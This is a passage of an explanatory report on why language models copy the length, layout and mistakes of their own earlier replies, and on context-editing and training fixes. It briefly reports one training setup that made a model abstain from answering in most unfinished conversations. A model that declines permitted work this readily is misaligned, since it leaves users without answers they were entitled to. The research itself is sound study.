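All three models did better with Clip Context than with the full history. Its advantage over a window is less certain. For Qwen3-8B, the gap of 4.0 points is several times the reported error of about 0.6 on each average, but Llama's gap is only 0.6. The summaries added nothing for Qwen3-8B and seem to have made the other two models worse, so the cut itself probably produced most of the benefit.

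The cut works best when it leaves only one past round. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 when the software kept one round, 67.1 when it kept three, and 62.1 when it kept six, which is below the score for a six-round window. The model also needs some history. It scored 62.2 when it could never see more than one past round and 68.7 when the upper limit was six, nearly as high as with a limit of twelve.

Cutting the conversation history can end a loop. In one household task, the agent got a response it didn't expect, decided that the task was impossible and wrote "exit" again and again. It stopped only when the software cut its history.

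Clip Context might be less effective against wordiness. If replies follow the average length of all earlier ones, with a gain of 0.5, a 600-word first reply adds 73 words to the thirteenth. Cutting the context to just the twelfth round reduces this to 38. But if the gain is 0.8 and the model adds a constant 30 words to each reply, replies get longer as the conversation goes on, so the cut keeps the longest one. The thirteenth reply is then 249 words with the cut and 238 without it. Removing every round would bring it back to 180. If only the last reply affects the length of the next, a cut that keeps the last reply has no effect.

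Commercial tools mostly remove material other than the model's replies. Anthropic's developer guide *Context editing* describes two kinds of automatic clearing. One removes old results from software tools, by default once the input passes 100,000 tokens, and keeps the latest three. The other removes Claude's old thinking. Neither shortens the visible text of Claude's replies.

Clearing tool results could make the model's own text more prominent. Suppose a context of 100,000 tokens contains 80,000 tokens of tool results and 20,000 that the model wrote. If the software clears 70,000 tokens of results, the model's share rises from 20% to 67%. The model's requests to use tools also stay in the context by default, and a long series of such requests seemed to trap the JetBrains agent. Nobody appears to have measured whether clearing results strengthens a model's imitation of its own text.

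### Replacing or selecting past replies

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, summaries and the other reduced histories used roughly an eighth of the full context. Each summary was a single sentence, much shorter than the summaries that agents use.

When compaction runs in Anthropic's software kit for developers, Claude writes a summary that replaces the whole conversation history. The summary covers the task, its current state, discoveries, next steps and anything else to preserve, such as the user's style requirements, so a request for short answers can survive. In the guide's example, the context shrinks to about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and the summary has headings and a numbered list. Because the summary is labelled as an assistant message, it becomes the only earlier reply left to copy. If models imitate the layout of their earlier replies, this long, structured summary could encourage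 more headings. Anthropic also offers a newer form of compaction that can keep the most recent turns word for word, including any padding.

A summary can also introduce mistakes. Wan and colleagues examined 15 failed attempts by an agent that searched the web for answers to hard questions. In ten, the summary stated something uncertain as fact. One summary stated that the television series "Savannah" matched the question, but also that one of the required cast members was unconfirmed. In seven attempts, the summary left out searches that had already failed, so the agent might repeat them.

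The effect on the agent's answers is harder to judge. When the agent had only a summary after each cut, it answered before the step limit on 63.7% of questions, and 37.4% of those answers were right. When it kept the last six rounds instead of a summary, it answered early on 30.9%, and 61.0% were right. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled it. But an agent that answers more questions early will probably include harder ones, which could also lower its accuracy. It answered 24% of all questions both early and correctly with summaries, compared with 19% without. Its final scores were close, at 27.7 with summaries and 29.3 without.

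#### An adaptive filter

Huang and colleagues use a filter to choose, before each reply, whether the model receives the full conversation history or a version with placeholders in place of its old replies. They first trained a classifier to predict whether GPT-5, acting as a judge, would rate the reply written with the full history above the one written with placeholders. Its inputs include the round number, the length of the history, the type of request and numerical representations of the text. Ties count against the full history, because the old replies then lengthen the input without improving the new reply.

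The filter then subtracts a penalty for length:

S = P − λ × (l / l̄),

where P is the predicted probability that the full history wins, l is the number of tokens in the model's earlier replies, l̄ is the average of l over all the turns studied, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If S is at least a threshold τ, the model reads the full history. Otherwise, it reads placeholders.

Long replies have to be more useful than short ones to stay in the context. With invented settings of λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, a reply twice as long as average stays only if P is at least 0.5, while a reply half as long as average needs a P of only 0.35.

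When GPT-5.2 read its own earlier replies with this filter applied, it kept over 99% of its full-history performance and used 87% as many tokens. The classifier also worked well for the other three models in the study without retraining, which suggests that the need for old replies depends more on the conversation than on the model.

A 13% saving is modest. The filter chose between the full history and placeholders, although summaries did better in the same study's main experiment. Choosing between full replies and summaries might save more. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the filtered history made replies shorter. The filter probably breaks the loop only part of the time, because the long replies return whenever the classifier labels the full history as necessary.

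#### Resetting when the model is uncertain

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, describe a system that resets the context when a model becomes less sure of what to write. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over all possible tokens v,

where p(v) is the probability of token v. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and compares the result with the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, the system takes three steps.

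1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one clear request.
2. A new instance of the model, with no history, answers that request.
3. The conversation continues from the new request and answer, without the old replies.

Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO on five of the tasks from Laban and Hayashi, in which users reveal an instruction in pieces. GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.3 in the ordinary conversation, 71.8 with ERGO and 73.8 when it received the whole instruction at once. Across five models, ERGO raised scores by an average of 56.6%.

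Resets can't account for all of this improvement if the reported averages are representative. GPT-4o-mini reset about once for every 29 pieces of instruction, and a question had about six pieces, so roughly one question in five had a reset. Even if every reset turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would rise by about 21 points, but it rose by 27.5. The scores for the ordinary conversations came from Laban and Hayashi's published results, while Khalid and colleagues ran ERGO on samples of 50 or 100 questions. Differences between the two sets of runs may explain part of the gap.

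A smaller test, with Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions per task, compared ways of timing the resets. ERGO raised scores on commands to software tools by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resetting after every five pieces and 4.5 for resetting at random, and it used fewer resets than either. On database queries, ERGO raised scores by 40.0 points, compared with 26.1 for fixed resets, but it reset more than twice as often, so its timing may not fully explain the larger gain.

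ERGO may ignore a reply that is merely long, because its trigger is based on entropy. Khalid and colleagues found almost no relationship between changes in entropy and changes in length in Phi-4, a small Microsoft model (a rank correlation of −0.01). That is good for a system meant to detect confusion, but it makes the trigger a poor fit for verbosity. Stock phrases are easy to predict, so padding could even lower a reply's average entropy. A developer who wanted to catch long replies could use the same reset with a trigger based on word count.

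### Leaving the history alone

Instructions and settings change how much the model writes, but they leave its earlier replies in the conversation, so it can still copy them.

*Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of instructions and examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python program that checks data files and calculates statistics, then received the program back with a request to improve its readability, maintainability and error handling. Bohr ran 40 sessions under each of four conditions: no system instructions, instructions to write "the minimum code that works", two examples of concise functions, and both the instructions and the examples. Bohr counted only the tokens in the programs.

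| System instructions | First program | After revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 2,826 | 266 (10%) |
| Examples | 2,036 | 2,304 | 268 (13%) |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 1,288 | 175 (16%) |
| Both | 759 | 885 | 126 (17%) |

Instructions shortened the first program by 57% and examples by 20%. Bohr concludes that instructions also restrain later growth, while examples affect only the first version. This is true when growth is measured in tokens, but in percentages the order reverses, and the programs with the strictest prompts grew the most. Tokens are the better measure if error handling takes about the same amount of code in any program, but percentages are better if a longer program has more places that need it.

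By either measure, the short programs stayed short. This doesn't show that the instructions were still working during the revision, because Gemini was revising its own short programs, which would probably have stayed short anyway. An experimenter could test this by removing the instructions just before the revision. The study also covers only two turns, so it can't show whether an instruction still works by the tenth.

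According to software developer Simon Willison's notes on a discussion of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adding examples to the system instructions is no longer best practice for models such as Claude Fable 5, and lists of things not to do can lower the quality of results. So "answer in about 100 words" may now work better than a sample answer or a list of banned habits, though the notes aren't specifically about reply length.

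Repeating an instruction is another option. Reminders lowered divergence from the reference model in *Drift No More?*, but the evidence on task scores is mixed. When GPT-4o-mini received all the user's earlier messages again at every turn, its average score rose from 44.3 to 54.0, still far below the 73.8 it scored when it got everything at once. This may be partly because its old replies were still in the context. Reminders also take up space in the context if they accumulate. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, recommends temporary system messages for Claude Fable 5.1 instead of a reminder on every turn.

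Some interfaces have settings for length, such as the verbosity setting OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 and Anthropic's effort setting. For reducing how often Claude thinks before answering, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends lowering the effort level before trying instructions, because instructions are sensitive to wording. In a long conversation, a setting also applies equally to every reply, however much text has built up. It doesn't remove the feedback, so some of the remaining excess will carry over into later replies.

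A hard cap sets the maximum number of tokens that the model can generate in a reply. It keeps replies from growing forever, but it's a poor way to set their normal length because it doesn't make them concise. If an answer would have run to 1,500 tokens, a 1,000-token cap cuts it off partway through, perhaps before the conclusion. The truncated text then enters the history as an example of a 1,000-token reply.

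### What to do about a 600-word answer

Suppose a user asks which bicycle tires to buy for gravel roads and gets a 600-word answer when 150 would have been enough. The user then asks how much air to put in them. The developer could delete the long answer, summarize it, shorten it in the stored conversation or add "be brief" to the next message.

With a gain of 0.5 and no constant push, the simple model predicts that the next reply will be 150 + 0.5 × 450 = 375 words without any intervention. For each method, the table shows what remains in the context and the length the same model predicts for the next reply.

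| Method | What the model can copy | Next reply | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the answer | Nothing, or a placeholder | 150 words | Placeholders for all old replies, measuring quality and task scores |
| Summarize it in 25 words | One short sentence | 88 words | Summaries of all old replies, measuring reply length and quality |
| Shorten it to 150 words | A reply of normal length | 150 words | None for visible replies |
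| Add "be brief" | All 600 words | Depends on the instruction | None after a long reply |

Only summaries have a measured effect on the length of the next reply, and that experiment summarized every past reply, not just one. The nearest evidence for shortening an earlier reply is Hristov's experiment, in which a shorter version of a model's earlier reasoning led to shorter reasoning later. The nearest evidence for telling the model to "be brief" comes from Bohr's instructions, which were present from the start and didn't have to counteract an earlier long answer.

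Deletion is the riskiest choice here, because the right tire pressure depends on which tires the model recommended. A summary would keep the recommendation, but if the model treats the summary as an example, its next answer may be too short. The prediction of 88 words is based on this possibility and assumes that the effect is equally strong in both directions.

Shortening the model's earlier replies can keep the facts while giving it an example of the right length to follow, so in theory it seems the best option. However, a person or program has to write the shorter version without adding mistakes. The user has also read the original, and may ask about "your third point" when the version the model sees has only two.

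A user can easily add "be brief" to a message, without any special software, but the earlier long answer can still lengthen the reply. If the instruction alone would produce 80 words and the carry-over from the long answer still adds 225, the reply will be 305 words long. A strong model may follow the instruction fully, as the best models did when Jiang and colleagues asked for exact word counts.

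A user can also ask for the same answer again in 100 words. The long version stays in the context, but the context now includes a short one too. If the next reply's length depends on the average length of past replies, it is 150 + 0.5 × 200 = 250 words. If it depends only on the last reply, it is 125. Regenerating the reply, in apps that allow it, would be better still because the new version normally replaces the old one in the context.

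### What the methods cost

Every method that removes text can remove something the model needs. GPT-4o-mini did better on average with Clip Context than with its full history, but it did worse on household chores (54.5 with Clip Context, 62.0 with the full history) and shopping (39.8 and 45.5). An agent searching a series of cupboards, for example, needs a record of which ones it has already opened. Wan and colleagues found that when such a dependency is longer than the history the agent keeps, success becomes almost impossible. ERGO has a similar weakness in open-ended conversation, because its rewritten request includes only what the user said. If the model proposed a plan and the user replied "do that", the rewritten request would leave out the plan.

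Removing a model's own text can also cause repetition. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026 that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported that it was forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Clearing the history therefore helps only when a model repeats itself because it is copying its earlier text, not when it does so because it can no longer see that text.

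#### Broken caching

Editing the history can also cost money. Providers cache the results of processing recent text so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for every reply. Cached results can be reused only for text that matches exactly from the beginning, so if a developer changes one early reply, Anthropic's system has to process everything after it again. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1.

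Suppose the 600-word answer is about 800 tokens and 20,000 tokens of conversation follow it. If the answer's tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, deleting them saves the equivalent of 80 full-price tokens on each later request. But the 20,000 tokens that follow are then billed at full price once, which adds the equivalent of 18,000 full-price tokens. Counting only input costs, the deletion would break even after 225 more requests.

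A developer can shorten the newest reply before the next request without losing the cache, because that reply is not yet part of the cached input. If the developer waits ten rounds, the same edit forces everything after that reply to be processed again.

Methods also differ in how often they break the cache. A sliding window drops its oldest round every turn, so the beginning of the input changes every turn. With Clip Context, the beginning changes only at each cut, and Wan and colleagues found that input was processed two to seven times as fast as with a sliding window. If the adaptive filter often switches between full replies and placeholders, breaking the cache could cancel out more than its 13% saving, because each switch changes the text from the first reply onward. Anthropic's clearing tool lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to remove, so that each break in the cache is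 worthwhile.

Anthropic restricts edits to earlier parts of a conversation on some of its newest models. On Claude Fable 5.1, for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, it by default rejects a request containing such an edit unless the developer agrees to drop the affected thinking. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 apply the check to every account when the request includes thinking from a later turn. Shortening an old reply, the most promising untested method, is therefore becoming harder on these models. Editing the newest visible reply should still work under these rules, since no later thinking depends on it.

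#### Quality lost to brevity

Strict length limits can make a model's work worse. On April 16, 2026, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be verbose, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system instructions. The line limited Claude to 25 words between uses of software tools and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. But in one of a broader set of tests run later, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

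The drop is small and comes from one evaluation, but the method was sound, because Anthropic removed individual lines to find out what each one did. Anthropic didn't test the two limits separately. The 25-word limit seems more likely to have caused the drop, since a model can use the text between tool calls to work out what to do next. A limit on the final reply alone might have been safe.

Bohr's short programs raise a similar concern. Nearly all of them passed the test, but it only checked that a program produced some output from a five-row file. The share of functions and classes with a written description fell from almost 100% to 38% under the instructions. Some of the missing text was probably padding, but a programmer who later has to change the code might want the rest.

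Settings carry the same risk as instructions. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, mainly because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks. Users complained that Claude seemed less capable, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

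## Can training make a model resist its own history?

Training can make a model much better at ignoring its earlier mistakes. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and raised its score from 65.9% to 82.5% on math problems revealed piece by piece. It is much less clear whether training can stop a model from copying the length of its earlier replies, because nearly all the experiments measured task scores. Training can also make a model discount earlier answers that were right.

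### Why ordinary training leaves the problem

A language model first learns from text that people wrote. Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it in that text. If the model predicts the wrong token, the next prediction still follows from the right one, so this training never makes the model continue from its own mistakes. In use, the model has to continue from its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

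Most reinforcement learning for language models treats the earlier turns as fixed and trains only the next reply, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. Such training doesn't penalize the model for a padded answer, even if that answer would lengthen the next ten.

Research on imitation, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, shows how bad the mismatch can get. Ross and Bagnell argued in 2010 that mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a system learns to steer from a driver who never leaves the lane, and has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step. After its first mistake it is somewhere the driver never went, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t of T therefore spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number of bad steps is at most

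ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2.

If ε is 1%, there can be up to 0.55 bad steps in 10 and 50.5 in 100 with compounding. Without it, there would be 0.1 and 1.

Excess length can grow in the same way. With a push of 30 words and a gain of 1, each reply is 30 words longer than the last, which adds up to 1,650 extra words after ten replies. With a gain of 0.25, near the low end of the rough estimates for length, the total is about 390. Growth with the square of the number of replies is a worst case, and most conversations probably stay far from it.

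In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy called scheduled sampling. It sometimes replaces the correct previous token with one the model chose, and does so more often as training goes on. Its weakness is that the target stays the same even when the previous token changes. If the original text is "I hope this helps" and the model chooses "to" instead of "this", it still learns to continue "I hope to" with "helps".

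DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, avoids this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011.

1. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It then acts on its own, mistakes included.
3. The expert gives the right action for every situation the learner got into.
4. The learner trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats.

If the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further error, errors grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. The drawback is that an expert has to label everything. Newer methods for language models replace the expert with something easier to obtain, such as an answer key or a copy of the same model that is given a cleaner history.

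Exposure bias is probably not the only reason for carry-over. People who write one long message often write another, so a model could learn even from good human conversations that long replies follow long replies.

### Preferring the action with less history

Context Preference Learning, from *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, uses the model itself as the expert but gives it less of the conversation history. Wan and colleagues assume that an agent imitates its earlier actions less when it sees fewer of them.

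1. An agent works on a task for at least 20 steps.
2. The model then chooses one action after reading as much of the history as possible (call it L) and another after reading only the last six rounds (S).
3. The software carries out L, so the history keeps filling up with the moves of an agent that may be stuck in a habit.
4. If the two actions differ, the software stores them as a pair with S marked as the better one. Nobody checks whether it really is.
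5. Training makes S more likely relative to L, with the six-round history as the input for both.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(S) / π₀(S)) − log(π(L) / π₀(L))]).

π is the probability that the model in training gives an action, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The first ratio is above 1 if training has made S more likely, and the second is above 1 if training has made L more likely. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, as in the reward-model formula, and β sets how quickly the loss falls as the difference grows. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of S and halves that of L, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. With the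 study's β of 0.01 it falls only to 0.686, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities further apart. A low learning rate and a 0.4% limit on the share of parameters that can change keep the model from changing too much.

Wan and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs from each of their eight agent tasks. These are the average task scores before and after training:

| What the agent reads | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
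|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Six-round window | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Cut with summaries | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Clip Context | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

The paper highlights gains of 7.6 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama, but these come from comparing a trained model using Clip Context with an untrained one using a window, so they include the benefit of cutting the history. Training alone added 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. The reported errors for Qwen's averages are around half a point, so Llama's gain could easily be chance.

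Even for Qwen, deleting history helped more than training the model to resist it. The trained model scored 59.0 with its full history, while the untrained model scored 64.9 with a six-round window. Nearly half of the gain from training, measured with the full history, came from one task, online shopping, where the score rose from 23.3 to 40.5.

The agents also trained on the same eight tasks they were tested on, so they may have learned each task separately. Wan and colleagues partly address this with a version that could change only 0.02% of the parameters, which they argue is too few for that. It still scored 71.0 with Clip Context. Testing on a task the model had never seen would be a better check.

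The study doesn't report reply length. Qwen's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, which suggests it kept those abilities. But the test questions aren't part of a conversation, so they don't measure whether the model still follows a format that a user asked for ten turns ago.

### What wrong answers do to later ones

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm wrong answers in the context do, using ten models and ten tasks. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and seven were open, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the main test, a question and a wrong answer labeled as the assistant's appear up to ten times in the context, followed by the question again. The user never points out the mistake. In another version, the user suggests the wrong answer.

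On 43 problems about shapes, the commercial models' accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the mistake was presented as their own and 39% when it came from the user. On coding problems, the drops were 36% and 45%. Each model had already failed its 50 coding problems once, so they were near the limit of its ability, where a bad example probably does the most harm. Gemini did worse even though it could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, whereas thinking had protected the Qwen3 models from wrong running totals.

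Accuracy fell further when the models were given more wrong answers. Across six multiple-choice tests, three of the small models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five. The planted answers were random wrong options, so most were not mistakes the models were already inclined to make. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, when the seven open models answered wrongly after five planted answers, they chose the planted option 65% to 94% of the time. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would do so 33% of the time.

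The models also became more certain. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy, which ERGO uses to detect confusion, fell from 0.58 with no history to 0.02 after five planted answers. The maximum here is 2, when all four options are equally likely.

Nam and colleagues conclude that being good at a problem gives a model little protection against planted answers. That seems right for the small models, where accuracy before and after two planted answers had rank correlations of only 0.23 to 0.47. Among the commercial models, the conclusion also seems to fit GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.13, but it fits Claude (0.52) and Gemini (0.73) less well.

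Even correct earlier answers narrowed later ones. One coding problem asks whether a single swap can turn a three-letter string into "abc". Claude's original program counted the letters that were out of place. After it saw a program that listed the answer for all six possible strings, it copied that program exactly. Claude had written 13 different programs over 50 attempts, but after seeing five copies of the example, it wrote only one.

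Replies to ordinary questions also became less varied. In 50 attempts at each question from PRISM, a collection of real users' messages, Gemini gave an average of 49.4 different replies, but only 7.9 after five copies of one reply. Asked whether people would buy a pill that flattens the stomach in three days, it gave the same reply, word for word, in 44 of the 50 attempts.

Those 44 replies are also the same length, which is the closest the study comes to measuring verbosity. But repeating the same question makes copying unusually easy. A user who asks it six times without complaint gives the model no reason to change its answer, and five identical replies are a stronger precedent than any normal conversation would contain. By contrast, when Vo and colleagues repeatedly asked for a random digit, with the model's own varied answers in the history, replies became more diverse.

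Models' answers on matters of opinion also changed. Models asked for a yes or no on 56 controversial claims went against their usual answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 28% when the opposite answer appeared as their own earlier reply, and to 18% when the user endorsed it.

### Training with planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues then trained three small models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They ran one version with wrong answers already in the context of the training questions, and an otherwise identical version without them. They trained on one set of questions about science and another about people's thoughts and feelings, and tested mainly on different sets. The table gives accuracy on two of those test sets.

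| Test and model | No history, untrained | Three wrong answers, untrained | Three wrong answers, ordinary training | Three wrong answers, trained with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8% | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 33.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B | 43.4% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 17.7% |
| Social IQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 69.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
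| Social IQA, Gemma 2 2B | 43.5% | 36.2% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| Social IQA, Qwen3-4B | 73.6% | 54.8% | 54.4% | 62.5% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 43% over ordinary training across all its tests with earlier wrong answers, but the models did not recover fully. On Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the two Qwen models regained 40% to 50% of the performance they had lost because of the wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B regained almost nothing.

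Gemma's result on GPQA-Diamond looks suspicious. After training with mistakes, it scored 33.8% with three wrong answers in the context but only 14.1% with no history. A model that ruled out the planted option and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. Gemma may therefore have learned to treat any answer it gave before as wrong, which would be a bad habit in real conversations, where most earlier answers are right.

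It could also be a coincidence. Without a history, Gemma scores below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer, and the planted answers may have shown it the right format. One could test this by planting correct answers instead and checking whether the trained model abandons them.

The training helped much less when the mistakes were the model's own. When Qwen3-4B tried each GPQA-Diamond question three times with its earlier attempts in the context, it scored 54.0% after training with mistakes and 53.0% after ordinary training. The difference was also one point for Qwen2.5-3B, but eight for Gemma. On Social IQA, no model gained more than two points. Nam and colleagues explain that their training restores an ability that a bad context has suppressed, but can't help with a problem the model couldn't already solve.

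### Learning from a copy with a clean history

Canonical-context on-policy distillation, from Lin and colleagues, is closer to DAgger. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, and its only advantage is that it gets the whole problem in one message. The student gets the problem in pieces, along with its own earlier replies and any guesses they contain.

1. The student goes through the conversation and writes its final answer.
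2. At each token of that answer, the software gives the teacher the clean problem and the part of the answer written so far.
3. The teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in *Drift No More?*, with the student as the tested model and the teacher as the reference, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. Suppose the student assigns 60% probability to a wrong number from its earlier guess and 40% to the right number, while the teacher assigns them 10% and 90%. The divergence at that token is 0.75. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the divergence drops to 0.04.

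Only the final answer counts toward the loss. In the earlier rounds the student doesn't have the whole problem, so copying a teacher that has all of it would train the student to guess.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 math conversations. Its math score in multi-turn conversations rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its score with the whole problem in one message stayed at 90.2%, so the gain came from handling the conversation better. The average over six kinds of task, five of which were not used in training, rose from 41.7 to 55.1. Supervised training on the same conversations raised that average to 49.3 but did not improve the math score. A larger, 14-billion-parameter teacher did worse than the model's own copy, which suggests that the student benefits from the teacher's clean view of the problem and not from extra knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B improved less in math, from 46.5%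 to 53.5%.

A harsher test started with a complete math problem and added an assistant turn that claimed to have solved it, usually with an answer that was one too high. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%. The training conversations contained guesses made before the problem was complete, so the resistance extended to a kind of bad history the model hadn't seen in training.

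Unlike the others, this study checked whether the model could still use its old replies when it needed them. On a version of the task that required information from one of its earlier replies, the trained model scored 82.5%, the same as on the original task. Lin and colleagues call this a narrow check, and they give no score for the untrained model. The result shows that the trained model can still find a fact in its history, but not that it would keep a tone or layout.

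### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues try to improve the history itself. Their method simulates a whole conversation during training, and each reply the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. The model gets a reward only at the end. If the user has revealed the whole problem, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the software has withheld part of it, the model gets 1 only for writing "Abstain".

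Early in training, the model rarely answers correctly at the end of a long conversation, which gives it little to learn from. Training therefore starts with short conversations.

1. The model practices on complete problems, and the software records its average reward.
2. It moves on to problems in two pieces, then three, up to five. It advances when its recent average reaches 80% of the recorded one, so a model that started at 0.90 needs 0.72.
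3. Finally, it gets a random number of pieces each time.

One training method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on problems split across several messages from 62.6% to 75.1% of its score when it got the whole problem in one message. When the problem was still incomplete, the model said so 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Supervised training on conversations from Gemini 2.5 Pro left the relative score almost unchanged at 62.7%.

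The reward for waiting needs careful balancing because saying "Abstain" is much easier to learn than solving the problem. Li, Chen and colleagues normally withheld pieces of the problem in 10% of Qwen3-1.7B's training conversations. When they raised this to 50%, the model abstained in 92.8% of unfinished conversations, but its score on problems given in pieces dropped to 27.4% of its score on problems given all at once, less than half the percentage before training.

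Both methods have results for Qwen3-8B on the same four kinds of task, with the instruction in pieces:

| Task | Clean-copy teacher: before | After | Reward for waiting: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 65.9 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| Python programs | 33.2 | 49.4 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| Database queries | 54.3 | 70.0 | 46.1 | 63.2 |
| Commands to software tools | 58.0 | 83.7 | 48.5 | 52.3 |

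The starting scores differ, so the two tests were evidently run slightly differently. Still, the clean-copy teacher looks better for commands to tools, where it gained 25.7 points and the other method gained 3.8. That gap is too large for the different starting scores to explain. The clean-copy teacher also used only math for training, while the other method used math and code.

The two could work together because they act on different parts of the loop. The clean-copy teacher helps a model respond well despite bad replies already in its history, and the reward for waiting discourages it from writing such replies.

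### Would this work for length?

None of these four methods has a published test on reply length or style. The only training result with a measured change in length is from *EIBench*, where replies no longer grew every round, though this may be because the users were calmer.

Rewarding a model for waiting should shorten conversations and leave the model less of its own text to copy, since it replies "Abstain" instead of giving a premature solution that might run to several hundred words. But a model that follows the length of its earlier replies could make its final answer too short. Users would also rather read a question about the missing detail than a single word.

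The clean-copy teacher is the easiest to adapt. At each token, it also gives a probability that the answer should end there, and its context contains no long replies to influence that probability. In the published version, the main training was on math, where the software stops the answer at the final number, so the student got little training in when to stop.

To reduce the effect of earlier replies on length, the teacher could read one-sentence summaries of them while the student reads the full versions. Huang and colleagues found that such summaries made the next reply about 25% shorter, so the teacher would tend to stop sooner. With a gain of 0.25, each extra word in one reply adds a quarter of a word to the next, so a 600-word answer where 150 words are enough adds about 110 words. Training that removed the entire gain would prevent that increase, but it would reduce the steady excess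 only from 40 words to 30, because the push toward long replies also affects the teacher. Reducing that push would require a different reward for the first reply.

Following its history can also help a model, because an earlier reply may contain work that the user wants to build on. A model that learned to ignore all its earlier replies would lose the useful ones along with the harmful ones. Li and colleagues found that, even in conversations that had gone badly, replacing a single old reply usually did not change the final score, and they suggest managing the history selectively, turn by turn.

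Format raises the same problem. If a user asks for every answer in a table, that request stays in the teacher's context even when the model's old replies are removed, so the student should learn to keep using tables. But if the model happened to use a table once and the user replied "yes, like that", the layout exists only in the model's old reply. A teacher that never saw that reply would train the student to drop the table. A fair test would therefore include both kinds of conversation and a third in which the model chose the table and the user never mentioned it. A well-trained model should keep the table in the first two, and in the third only when it suits the new question.
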